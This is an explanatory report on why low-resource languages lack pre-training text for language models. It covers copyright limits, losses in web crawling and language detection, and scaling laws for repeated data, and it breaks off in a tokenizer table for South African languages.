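# Scarce Text and Copyright: Limits on Pre-Training Data for Low-Resource Languages

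## How models learn from text, and which languages are short of it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next and adding one. Chatbots, translation tools and writing assistants all use this ability, and models learn nearly all of it from text that people wrote. English has trillions of words of such text, and most other languages have far less. Glottolog, a catalogue that linguists maintain, listed 7,674 spoken first languages in March 2026 (*About Languoids*). Fewer than 100 languages have enough text online to make a real difference to modern training, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026). Much of the good text in the other languages is in copyrighted books and newspapers.

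### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Developers start from a corpus, a collection of text prepared for training or research. Most open corpora begin as web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that keeps a public archive of the web. Common Crawl (2024) has acknowledged that its data has always leaned towards English and asked speakers of other languages to send addresses of sites it may have missed.

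A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model is a mathematical function, so it needs numbers as input. A common English word is often a single token, but the tokenizer may split a long word into several tokens in a language it handles badly. So no single rate converts word counts into token counts for all languages.

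A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates training with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. The training software feeds in the words "There are few", and the model returns the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software compares these probabilities with the word Jane Austen wrote, "people", and adjusts the weights to make "people" slightly more probable after that opening. It does the same for every later token in the passage, and then for a huge number of other passages.

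Developers don't give the model grammar rules or a dictionary. If its weights come to reflect how a language forms plurals, that is because the corpus contained plurals and predicting them correctly reduced the error.

One full pass over the corpus is an epoch. A developer who wants to train on 30 billion tokens but has only 3 billion must run ten epochs. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) compared its new web corpus with four older multilingual ones by training small models on each. Only two of the four older corpora had enough Hindi for a run of 30 billion tokens without an excessive number of epochs, even though Hindi is one of the most widely spoken languages in the world. Recent large models train on far more text, amounting to trillions of tokens. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise passages word for word, which becomes a legal matter when the passages are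 under copyright.

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further on smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Pre-training often takes orders of magnitude more data than these later stages, and the model learns most of its general language ability from it, so a shortage of text is most harmful during pre-training.

### Why the text decides

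Tests across many languages show a clear link between how much text a language has and how well models handle it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on 30 languages. In one task, the model translated English sentences into another language and back, and a panel of models from three companies judged how much of the meaning had survived. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. This means that ten times the share goes with roughly the same improvement whether a language starts from 0.001% or 0.1%.

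Crawl share is only a proxy for training data, because the companies behind the leading models rarely publish what they trained on. The software that labels pages by language also probably misses many pages in non-Latin scripts. Large languages get more testing and more of the later training from the big developers, so pre-training text may not explain the whole correlation. The penalty for small languages has also been shrinking with successive model releases. Still, a correlation this strong across languages with such different grammars and scripts would be hard to explain if the amount of text mattered little.

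Burkert and colleagues also found that a model can translate tolerably without having a good grasp of grammar. Linguists wrote sentences to trip the models up, half of them containing an error, and the best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models mostly failed by accepting sentences that contained errors. The linguists kept only items that had already fooled at least two models, so the score is a poor measure of everyday error rates, but it shows that fluent output can hide an incomplete command of the language.

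The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Many of the smallest corpora in FineWeb2 consist almost entirely of pages from the Bible or Wikipedia, and a model can hardly learn from those pages the vocabulary of a clinic or a football report.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many speakers it has. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but accounts for 0.010% of the pages in a 2026 crawl, according to Burkert and colleagues. Basque has about 750,000 speakers and nearly five times Tagalog's share. The difference comes from what people write online and which language they write it in. The Philippine internet is largely in English.

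*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides a common measure of how much data each language has. It sorts 2,485 languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages as a proxy for raw text and the number of entries in two established dataset catalogues as a proxy for labelled data. Labelled data is text or speech that people have annotated for a particular task.

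| Class | Name | Situation in 2020 | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually no raw text or labelled data | 2,191 | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | Indonesian, Hebrew |
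| 4 | The Underdogs | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | Dutch, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | English, Japanese |

Class 0 holds 88% of the languages in the scheme and has about a billion speakers. Joshi and colleagues saw that pre-training would leave these languages further behind. Older methods needed labelled examples for each task, which a determined team could produce by hand. Pre-training relies on raw text, so it helped class 3 languages a good deal but did nothing for languages that had none.

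Amharic has some 22 million speakers but little text, and is in class 2. Basque is a small language with a lot of text. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) lists it among the high-resource languages of classes 4 and 5, and FineWeb2 holds about three times as many words of Basque as of Amharic. Joshi and colleagues compared Dutch, which had 29 million native speakers and two million Wikipedia articles, with Somali, which had 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles.

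The scheme has aged, though. Wikipedia is a poor gauge of how much text a language has, as *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) points out, and a count based on Common Crawl would serve better. Zamir and colleagues took a similar route and set up four tiers by the number of words in FineWeb2:

- extreme-low: up to 5 million words
- low: from 5 million to 2 billion
- mid: from 2 billion to 100 billion
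- high: more than 100 billion

By this measure Basque, with roughly 700 million words, drops into the low tier alongside Amharic. Even Icelandic, which Zamir and colleagues single out for its strong web presence, falls just short of the middle tier. A small language described as having much text has a lot for its number of speakers, but still very little compared with what a modern model is trained on.

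Researchers also disagree about where "low-resource" ends. Some stop at class 2, while *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) extends the label to class 3, which includes Indonesian and Thai, two languages that current models already support fairly well. A claim that a method "works for low-resource languages" can therefore mean different things. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of definitions, found that broader uses of the term also take into account money, history, the supply of trained people, and how much say a community has in the technology built for its language. These factors help explain why text is missing, but pre-training itself depends on how much usable text is available.

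### Copying, training and passing on

Some of that text exists but is under copyright. Copyright gives the author, publisher or other rights holder exclusive rights over a work. The two that matter most for training data are the right to reproduce the work and the right to distribute copies of it.

Unlike reading a newspaper, training a model on one requires copying it, usually many times, even if the developer later deletes the files. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, developers download the text, move it between storage systems, convert it to other formats and produce filtered versions. They then copy the finished dataset to fast storage for the training run, which makes further temporary copies as it feeds the text to the model in batches.

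These acts may infringe copyright, even when anyone can read the text online, unless the developer has a licence or the law provides a defence or exception. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which courts judge case by case. EU law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of works, under certain conditions, but rights holders can opt out. Developers then need authorisation, typically through a licence, to train on those works, as the law firm CMS explains in *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*.

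Suppose a weekly newspaper in a language with 400,000 speakers has scanned seventy years of issues and put them on its website, free to read. The archive contains about 40 million words, equal to a sixth of all the Amharic in FineWeb2. It would add very little to the text available in English, but it may be the largest body of edited prose in the newspaper's own language.

*May it be copied?* A university team wants to download the scans and extract the text. Even though the website is free to access, the team may not be allowed to do this. Unless an exception in its country's law applies, it needs permission from the publisher and possibly from freelance writers, who can hold the rights to their own articles. The oldest issues may be out of copyright, in which case the team can copy them without permission.

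Permission to copy a text may not include permission to train a model on it. Say the publisher agrees that the university may copy the archive to build a search tool for linguists. The university then holds the files lawfully, but the agreement does not cover pre-training a language model, which requires more copies and serves another purpose. Unless a copyright exception covers the training, the team has to ask again. This time the publisher agrees, on the condition that the model is used only for research.

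The publisher refuses to let the team pass the corpus on, because it sells libraries access to the archive's text and a free download would undercut those sales. Permission to train on a corpus does not include permission to redistribute it, which means giving copies to others. The team may describe its corpus and report its results. It may also be able to release the model if the licence allows, although the U.S. Copyright Office sees a strong argument that sharing a model's weights also copies any protected passages the model has memorised. But the team cannot give the 40 million words to a second team that wants to train the same model to check the results.

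The same problem arises well beyond this newspaper. A language has little text to begin with, and copyright or licence terms keep developers from using part of it, often the part that editors have checked. A model trained on the rest handles the language less well. A developer who gets permission to use the protected text may not be allowed to share it, in which case other researchers cannot tell whether a better score came from a better method or from text they do not have.

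## How much usable text a small language has

Copyright is one reason a language runs short of training text. Developers also lose much of what speakers have put online in the process of turning web pages into a corpus, and several steps in that process affect small languages the most.

### What the big corpora contain

In November 2025 a publicly funded European consortium released what was probably the largest open multilingual corpus at the time. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev et al., 2025) describes how the consortium extracted about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages from 7.2 petabytes (7.2 million gigabytes) of archived web pages. English has about 16 trillion tokens, Norwegian 52 billion, Basque 3.2 billion and Galician 3.1 billion. There are roughly 300 English tokens for every Norwegian one, 5,000 for every Basque one and 5,200 for every Galician one. Spanish, Galician's much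 larger neighbour, has over 200 times as much text as Galician.

The same tokenizer gives comparable totals for three other collections. FineWeb is the English companion of FineWeb2, HPLT 2.0 is the consortium's previous release, and MADLAD-400 is an older corpus from Google.

| Corpus | English | Norwegian | Basque | Galician | English tokens per Basque token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 trillion | 52 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.1 billion | 5,000 |
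| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 17 trillion | 53 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 11,000 |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 trillion | 42 billion | 2.0 billion | 2.7 billion | 2,000 |
| MADLAD-400 | 1.7 trillion | 22 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.3 billion | 1,100 |

The English total differs tenfold between these corpora and the Basque total only about twofold, so the ratio of English to Basque depends mostly on how the developers treated English. Part of the difference in the English totals comes from repeated pages. For most languages in HPLT 3.0, including Basque, the consortium removed near-duplicates across the whole collection, but for English, Russian and Chinese it did so only within each crawl, to save computing time. An English page that stayed online for years can therefore be counted several times. The ratio for unique text is probably below 5,000 to 1, although even the lowest ratio in the table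 is above 1,000 to 1.

Counting tokens instead of words makes the gap between Basque and English look smaller. FineWeb2's 712 million Basque words come to 1.5 billion tokens, or about 2.1 tokens per word, whereas English needs about 1.3 with a similar tokenizer. HPLT 3.0 has roughly 8,000 English words for each Basque word. But Basque often uses word endings where English uses separate prepositions and articles, so comparing tokens may be fairer.

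Text in small languages grows more slowly than the amount of data crawled. HPLT 3.0 used almost five times as much Common Crawl data as HPLT 2.0, but the amount of Basque text grew by only 60%, Norwegian by 24% and Galician by 15%. Stricter removal of duplicates held these figures down, but they still suggest that crawlers had already found a large part of the Galician pages they can reach.

### Getting into the crawl

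A crawler starts from a list of addresses, downloads the pages and follows the links in them. It easily misses sites that few others link to, which may include a village newspaper or a school in a small language area. Common Crawl appealed for addresses to help it find such sites. Vaughan (2025), in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*, counted 67 contributors and over 4,700 new addresses after almost a year. By comparison, one monthly crawl reaches 45.5 million hosts (Vaughan, 2026, *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*).

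Some sites also use a robots.txt file to list pages that automated crawlers should not fetch. HPLT draws partly on the Internet Archive, another non-profit web archive, and from that source the consortium excluded any page that its site had barred at any time during a crawl lasting several years. English has plenty of other pages to replace those, but a language with three newspapers may lose a third of its news if one of them bars crawlers.

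Common Crawl publishes the share of pages in each language. The table shows some of the shares Vaughan gave for the September 2025 crawl, with rough page counts for a crawl of 2.1 billion pages, the size of the February 2026 crawl.

| Language | Share of pages | Approximate number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.1% | 128 million |
| Norwegian | 0.32% | 6.7 million |
| Icelandic | 0.042% | 870,000 |
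| Basque | 0.031% | 640,000 |
| Galician | 0.028% | 590,000 |
| Welsh | 0.0094% | 200,000 |
| Irish | 0.0069% | 145,000 |
| Māori | 0.0014% | 29,000 |
| Greenlandic | 0.0009% | 19,000 |

Each language's share varies between crawls. The 2026 figures that Burkert and colleagues used put Basque closer to 0.05%. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses the official statistics for the crawl CC-MAIN-2026-34 and counts 122 languages below 0.1%. The number of speakers in its title is much less certain than this count, because it has speaker estimates for only seven of the 122 languages.

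These statistics leave out most of the world's languages. They come from CLD2, a detector that can identify 160 languages, about 2% of those in Glottolog. According to Common Crawl (2024), CLD2 examines only HTML pages, and the published share counts only the main language of each page. Sardinian, Cornish and Chokwe have no share because CLD2 has no label for them. The archive may well contain pages in these languages, but they would be labelled as another language or not labelled.

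### From page to plain text

An archived page is mostly code, menus, advertisements and cookie notices, and extraction software has to find the article among them. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, report that HPLT 2.0 started from 4.5 petabytes and had 62 terabytes left after this step, about 75 times less. Most of the removed material was no loss, but the extractor also fails on some pages that do contain an article. The developers chose to drop those pages rather than use a cruder method that leaves the menus in. That choice is sensible for English but does more harm to a language like Irish, which has much less text to lose.

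The step leaves stray menu items, broken-off sentences and similar debris in some documents. Speakers of 23 languages checked random samples of HPLT 3.0, averaging 348 documents per language, and marked the documents with these problems. The estimated share ranged from 0–3% in Catalan and German to 52–62% in Bosnian, with English at 29–43% (95% confidence intervals). Some of the differences come from how the reviewers judged the text. One Czech reviewer marked 34% of documents as unnatural, a related and equally vague category, while another marked 1%.

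### Labelling the language

The developers next sort the documents by language, the step that causes the most problems for small languages. Sorting billions of pages requires a fast detector, so most pipelines use simple models that identify a language from short sequences of letters. These models work well on clean test sentences but much worse on web text.

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) audited 205 single-language corpora from five public datasets. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable.

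The HPLT 3.0 reviewers found the right language in nearly all documents for most of their 23 languages. The main exception was Bosnian, where 66–75% of documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, but the detector had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so it put most of those pages under Bosnian and some under Croatian. About 34% of the "Bosnian" documents came from Serbia's .rs domain and 15% from Bosnia's .ba. FineWeb2 uses a different detector but may have a similar problem. It has more Bosnian than Croatian (9.1 billion words against 6.6 billion), whereas CLD2 finds nearly four times as many Croatian pages as Bosnian.

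Asturian does have its own label, but it closely resembles Spanish, and 19–31% of its documents were in the wrong language. Oepen and colleagues also ran a second detector over the individual segments of each corpus, which are roughly lines or sentences. It labelled 2% of segments in the Sicilian corpus as Sicilian and 76% as Italian. The corpus for Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra, came out as 3% Minangkabau and 59% Indonesian, and the Egyptian Arabic corpus as 5% Egyptian Arabic and 88% standard Arabic. The second detector can also confuse related languages, so these figures may overstate the errors. This problem did not arise for languages with their own script. The detector labelled 91% of segments in the Amharic corpus as Amharic, and the figure for Georgian and Khmer was 93%.

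A language's rarity makes all this worse. Let *x* be the language's true share of all pages, *r* the proportion of its pages that the detector recognises, and *f* the proportion of other pages that it wrongly gives the same label. The share of documents under the label that really belong there, called precision, is then

precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Suppose a detector recognises 95% of a language's pages and mislabels one in a thousand other pages as that language. If the language makes up 40% of the web, 99.8% of the resulting corpus is correct. At Basque's share, 0.03%, the figure is about 22%, and at 0.001% it is below 1%. Basque probably does much better than this in practice, because it resembles no other language and few pages are mistaken for it. A rare language closely related to a widely used one lacks this advantage.

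Penedo and colleagues saw the effect in FineWeb2, which covers over 1,000 languages in 5 billion documents from crawls up to April 2024. They had native speakers check samples of 2,000 documents labelled as one of three languages. Only 2.1% of the documents labelled Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, were in Gilaki. The share was 1.75% for Moroccan Arabic and 69% for Bavarian.

They then added a filter for small languages, built from lists of distinctive words. A word goes on a language's list if at least 85% of its occurrences in a large multilingual collection are in that language, and the filter drops any document with no listed words. This raised the share of correctly labelled documents to 95% for Bavarian, 27% for Gilaki and 4% for Moroccan Arabic. It also removed about 2% of the genuine Bavarian documents and 11% of the genuine Moroccan Arabic ones. Nigerian Pidgin shares most of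 its words with English, so its list was short and the filter removed too much. The developers restored pages whose addresses contained terms such as "naija" or "pidgin".

Moroccan Arabic is among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2, with 2.4 million documents labeled as Moroccan Arabic. If the audit's 4% holds for all of them, only about 100,000 are actually in the language. Rankings based on FineWeb2's word counts, such as the four tiers of Zamir and colleagues, inherit such errors.

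#### Why Swahili gained from losing two-thirds of its documents

A language detector gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, and developers discard documents that score below a threshold. Burchell and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for every language in HPLT 2.0. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues looked for a better rule by training small models in nine languages on data filtered at various thresholds. They trained each model on 30 billion tokens and then tested it.

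The best Arabic model came from dropping about 5% of the documents, but the Swahili models improved with much heavier filtering. Without a threshold, the Swahili model scored 8.8 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A threshold of 0.3 removed 64% of the documents labelled as Swahili and raised the score to 10.9, while a threshold of 0.544 removed 70% and raised it to 11.6. All these models trained on the same number of tokens, so the gain came from better text.

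The detector's confidence was below 0.19 for half of the documents it labelled Swahili, so those labels were close to guesses. Many of the documents were probably in other languages or were not running text. Discarding them made the corpus look much smaller but probably removed little real Swahili.

From these tests came a formula that sets the threshold for every language automatically:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

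The cutoff for each language is its median confidence score minus one standard deviation, kept between 0.3 and 0.9. French gets 0.82, and Russian reaches the upper limit. For Swahili, the formula alone would have set the cutoff below 0.19 and kept more than half the documents, so the useful filtering came from the fixed minimum of 0.3.

The formula fell within the best range for seven of the nine languages, all but Chinese and Hindi. Swahili and Telugu had the least text of the nine, but each has hundreds of millions of words, so it is unknown whether the formula suits a language with 200 documents.

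#### Detectors that learned from bad examples

The FineWeb2 pipeline at first labeled two terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with about a million speakers and little presence online. Most of the text was English and German. A later check requires every document to contain at least two of the language's most common words. It missed the error because the developers had taken those words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, and the list contained many English words.

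Editors of small Wikipedias often copy articles from the English edition to translate later, but many are never translated. The reference sections are often in English too. Language detectors are commonly trained on Wikipedia, so they may learn from such pages to label English text as Dagbani. Penedo and colleagues removed the references and the English articles and drew up a new list of common words, which eliminated over 99% of the text that had been labelled Dagbani.

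Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set of web text in 109 languages, includes text that existing detectors assign to the wrong language. They label an English citation of a Nigerian news story as Dagbani, and a row of French hotel-rating categories as Maltese. Earlier test sets contained no web text, so they did little to reveal such errors. Speakers recruited through language communities, including the African network Masakhane, supplied the correct labels. A better detector could recover text in small languages from pages already in the archives.

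### Duplicates and quality filters

Deduplication removes copies, so in principle a language loses no content, but it changes how much text some languages appear to have. In HPLT 2.0, which removed duplicates only within each crawl, 32% of the segments in the corpus of Nuer, a language of South Sudan, were unique. In HPLT 3.0 the figure is 98%. For Wolof, it rose from 36% to 89%. A good part of the HPLT 2.0 text in both languages was the same material collected again in later crawls.

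Quality filters remove a substantial amount of text. They discard documents with too many repeated lines, too few words, odd punctuation or an unusual average word length. Developers worked out most of these rules on English, and the same limits do not suit other languages well because, for example, German words are longer than English ones and Chinese words are much shorter. FineWeb2 therefore sets its limits using statistics for each language, usually from its Wikipedia. Even so, each of the three groups of filters its developers chose removed between 26% and 47% of the text on average when tested on its own.

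To apply such rules, the software must first split a text into words, and many small languages have no tool for this. FineWeb2 uses the tool of a related language instead, such as the Italian one for Sicilian and Neapolitan. In some of the larger languages, models trained on corpora that specialists had built by hand were better than models trained on FineWeb2.

Strict filtering of a big language still leaves enough text to train on. HPLT 3.0 has 658 billion tokens of Spanish, so Oepen and colleagues could train one model on the 100 billion tokens that a quality score ranked highest, another on the lowest and a third on a random selection. The lowest-ranked text gave a clearly worse model, while the highest-ranked was no better than the random selection, perhaps because it was too uniform. Nobody can run this experiment in Basque, because training on 100 billion tokens already takes about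 31 epochs of all the Basque text in HPLT 3.0.

A larger corpus isn't necessarily better, either. When Oepen and colleagues trained identical models on the four collections in the first table, the oldest and smallest, MADLAD-400, gave the best average results over seven languages, with HPLT 3.0 second. They had no explanation for this and called for further study. They also meant to include Basque and Galician, the two smallest of the nine languages, but the available tests gave no steady signal for them, so the experiment could not show which corpus is better for either language.

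### Bibles, Wikipedias and machine translation

FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and 474 have more than 1,000. About 640 have 100 documents or fewer, often under 20.

Religious organisations wrote much of the text in these small corpora. In 1,320 of the 1,868 corpora, or about 70%, more than half the documents come from sites devoted to the Bible or from Wikipedia and its sister projects, with the Bible sites accounting for most of that. HPLT 3.0 covers far fewer languages, but in up to 25 of them biblical sites alone supply over half the documents. They supply 93% for Sango, 98% for Chokwe and, after rounding, 100% for Bemba, which has millions of speakers in Zambia. "Jehovah's Witnesses" is one of the most frequent phrases in the Tswana corpus.

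Some of this imbalance is real, because missionaries have translated scripture into many languages that have little else online. But the detectors probably add to it, because for many languages the only clean text available for training one is a Bible translation. A detector trained on it will recognise scripture easily but may miss a football report in the same language, which is then mislabelled or discarded for low confidence. The corpus would then contain a larger share of biblical text than the web it came from.

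Wikipedia's share has fallen as developers have removed more duplicates. It supplied at least a quarter of the documents for more than 20 languages in HPLT 2.0, but for only seven in HPLT 3.0. It still supplies 85% of the documents for Santali, a language of eastern India.

Other corpora contain a lot of spam. The name of a betting company, Mostbet, occurs 20 million times in the North Azerbaijani part of HPLT 3.0, where only 43% of the segments are unique. Phrases about football betting are among the most frequent in the Javanese part.

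Machine translation is harder to spot, because the result looks like ordinary prose in the right language. Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked at sentences that exist online in many languages at once. The translations were poor enough to suggest that machines had produced them, and such text made up a large part of all the web content in lower-resource languages. Much of it seemed to come from low-quality English pages that someone had translated in bulk. A model that trains on these pages learns from the errors of an earlier, usually weaker, system. (Some developers also translate good English text on purpose, and they at least know what they are adding.)

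HPLT's developers drop pages whose code contains traces left by translation software. This catches a site with an automatic translation plug-in, but not an article that someone ran through a translator and pasted into an ordinary page.

### Text that crawls miss

All the losses so far concern web pages, but many archives, ministries and universities publish in PDF, which HPLT and FineWeb2 leave out because they extract text only from HTML. Until March 2025 Common Crawl also cut off every file at one mebibyte, about a million bytes. The limit is now five mebibytes, and a scanned newspaper issue can easily be larger than that. A scan is also only a picture of a page, so it yields no text until someone runs character recognition on it. For the weekly newspaper with seventy years of scanned issues, the corpus might include the web page that lists the issues but none of the 40 million words in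 them.

Paywalls hide much of the current news. A crawler has no subscription, so it collects at most the headline and opening lines. In a small language, newspapers may employ most of the professional writers and editors, and the corpus lacks the articles they sell.

Most books have never been on the open web. National libraries hold many of them because legal deposit laws in many countries require publishers to hand over copies of what they print. Some of these libraries have scanned their holdings, and Norway's has a very large digital collection of books and newspapers. For a language with a long tradition of printing, such collections may contain more edited prose than any web crawl, though much of it is still under copyright.

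Many languages have no such reserve. Their speakers may use them at home and at the market but write in English, French or Indonesian, which they learned at school. Some of these languages have radio recordings and oral histories, but these must be transcribed before they can serve as training text, and a language without a settled spelling needs one first.

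## How a shortage of text lowers model quality

A developer who has used up the 3.2 billion tokens of Basque in HPLT 3.0 can train on them again, add text in other languages or settle for a smaller model. Experiments since 2023 give a fair idea of the drawbacks of each choice.

### Training on the same text again

Researchers compare models by their loss on text kept out of training. The loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the tokens that come next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of e³, or about 20, which means the average uncertainty in the model's predictions is equivalent to a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens.

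For training with a single epoch, researchers commonly predict the loss with the Chinchilla law of 2022, named after a model from DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text increases. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many small training runs.

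The law assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on English web text, some of them for hundreds of epochs, to find out what repeated text is worth. They replaced D with an effective number of tokens, D':

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four epochs mean R = 3. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. R* measures how slowly this value falls. Its value, estimated from the training runs, is about 15.4, which means each repeat is worth roughly 6% less than the previous one.

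For four epochs of Basque, the formula gives

D' = 3.2 + 3.2 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 11.9 billion

After four epochs on 3.2 billion tokens of text, the model has trained on 12.8 billion tokens and learned about as much as it would have from 11.9 billion new ones. After 16 epochs it has trained on 51 billion tokens, worth 34 billion new ones. However long training continues, the total is never worth more than about 52 billion new tokens (3.2 billion × 16.4).

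Repeating text a few times is therefore almost as good as training on new text. In the largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion weights trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

A common rule of thumb is that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should use about 20 training tokens for each weight. At that ratio, one epoch of Basque is enough for a model with 160 million weights, four epochs are enough for about 600 million, and the ceiling of 52 billion effective tokens is enough for 2.6 billion. The 16 trillion English tokens in HPLT 3.0 would be enough for 800 billion weights without repetition.

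The rule understates the shortage of Basque text. Developers now often train small models on far more text than it recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per weight. At that ratio, even 52 billion tokens would be enough only for a model with 26 million weights.

### When repetition does harm

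In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, extra epochs can stop helping but never do harm. In practice, repetition encourages a model to memorise its training text, which makes it worse at predicting new text. This effect is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues observed it and excluded most of the affected runs when they estimated R*. Kim and colleagues observed it with a corpus of 200 million tokens, where a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even though they had chosen the best number of epochs for each.

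Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and added a penalty to the law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

Repeated tokens now count in full, but the last term adds to the loss with every repeat. That term grows faster for a large model on a small corpus, because such a model has more capacity to memorise. This version, with the single new constant P, accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the paper's multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the older formula. Fitting the older formula to the paper's own runs gave an R* of 7.8, half the original value.

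| Epochs of Basque | Tokens trained on (billions) | Effective tokens if R* = 15.4 (billions) | Effective tokens if R* = 7.8 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 51.2 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| 31 | 99.2 | 45.5 | 27.6 |
| No limit | – | 52.5 | 28.2 |

The choice of R* hardly matters at four epochs. At 31 epochs, roughly the number a 100-billion-token training run would need, it changes the result by 18 billion tokens.

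Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a more flexible penalty with four constants, which accounts for 99% of the variation. For a model with a billion weights and 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, this penalty is much less favourable to long training. Going from one epoch to four lowers the predicted loss by 0.19, but overfitting adds back 0.02. Continuing to 16 epochs lowers it by another 0.11, but overfitting adds 0.27, so the loss ends up about where it was after one epoch. The predicted loss is lowest at around six epochs. These figures are extrapolations, because the constants come from English and the multi-epoch runs used at most 800 million unique tokens.

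The two laws also lead to different model sizes. Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer epochs than Muennighoff and colleagues did, and tested this with 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation. Perplexity was 23.9 with the older law's choice of 500 million weights and seven epochs, and 22.9 with the newer law's choice of 700 million weights and five epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants for single-epoch training, which Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated from another group's runs. With constants from Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, the older law also leads to larger models.

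No single value of R* is likely to suit every language. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that larger datasets can be repeated more times, based on a mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of model and on experiments with language models. A language with 3 million tokens, which already has less text than Basque, would then also gain less from each repeat.

#### Getting more out of each token

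Developers usually limit overfitting with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step and so makes it harder for the model to memorise passages. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual strength of weight decay. They also trained several models on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined effect of these measures.

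That figure is a limit that assumes unlimited computing power. More practically, they trained a single model with 300 million weights to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage. Lovelace and colleagues confirmed the value of strong weight decay. Ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% and raised R* to 14, but it worsened models trained for only one epoch.

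Other researchers have switched to diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage and so get many different exercises from the same text. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), these models do better than ordinary next-word models when text is scarce.

Even a fivefold gain would make Basque's 3.2 billion tokens worth only 16 billion, a thousandth of the number of English tokens in the same corpus.

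### Words in too many pieces

A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from a sample of text, usually by merging the letter sequences that occur most often, so it splits words from a language with little text in the sample into several tokens. A tokenizer's fertility in a language is the average number of tokens it uses per word, which is about 2.1 for the Basque in FineWeb2 and 1.3 for English.

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at a time. A window of 100,000 tokens holds about 77,000 English words but only about 48,000 Basque ones. Many companies charge by the token, so a thousand words of Basque cost about 60% more to process than a thousand words of English. Answers in Basque also take longer, because the model produces one token at a time.

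Basque expresses more in each word, so a fairer comparison uses the same sentences in every language. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus, a tokenizer and a model for South Africa's eleven official written languages. It reports how many tokens the tokenizer needs for 701 sentences from SIB-200, a test that has the same sentences in about 200 languages.

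| Language | Tokens for the 701 sentences | Compared with English | Text in the training corpus (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77,191 | – | 741 |
| Afrikaans | 78,995 | +2% | 2,476 |
| isiZulu | 81,336 | +5% | 320 |
| isiXhosa | 81,956 | +6% | 152 |
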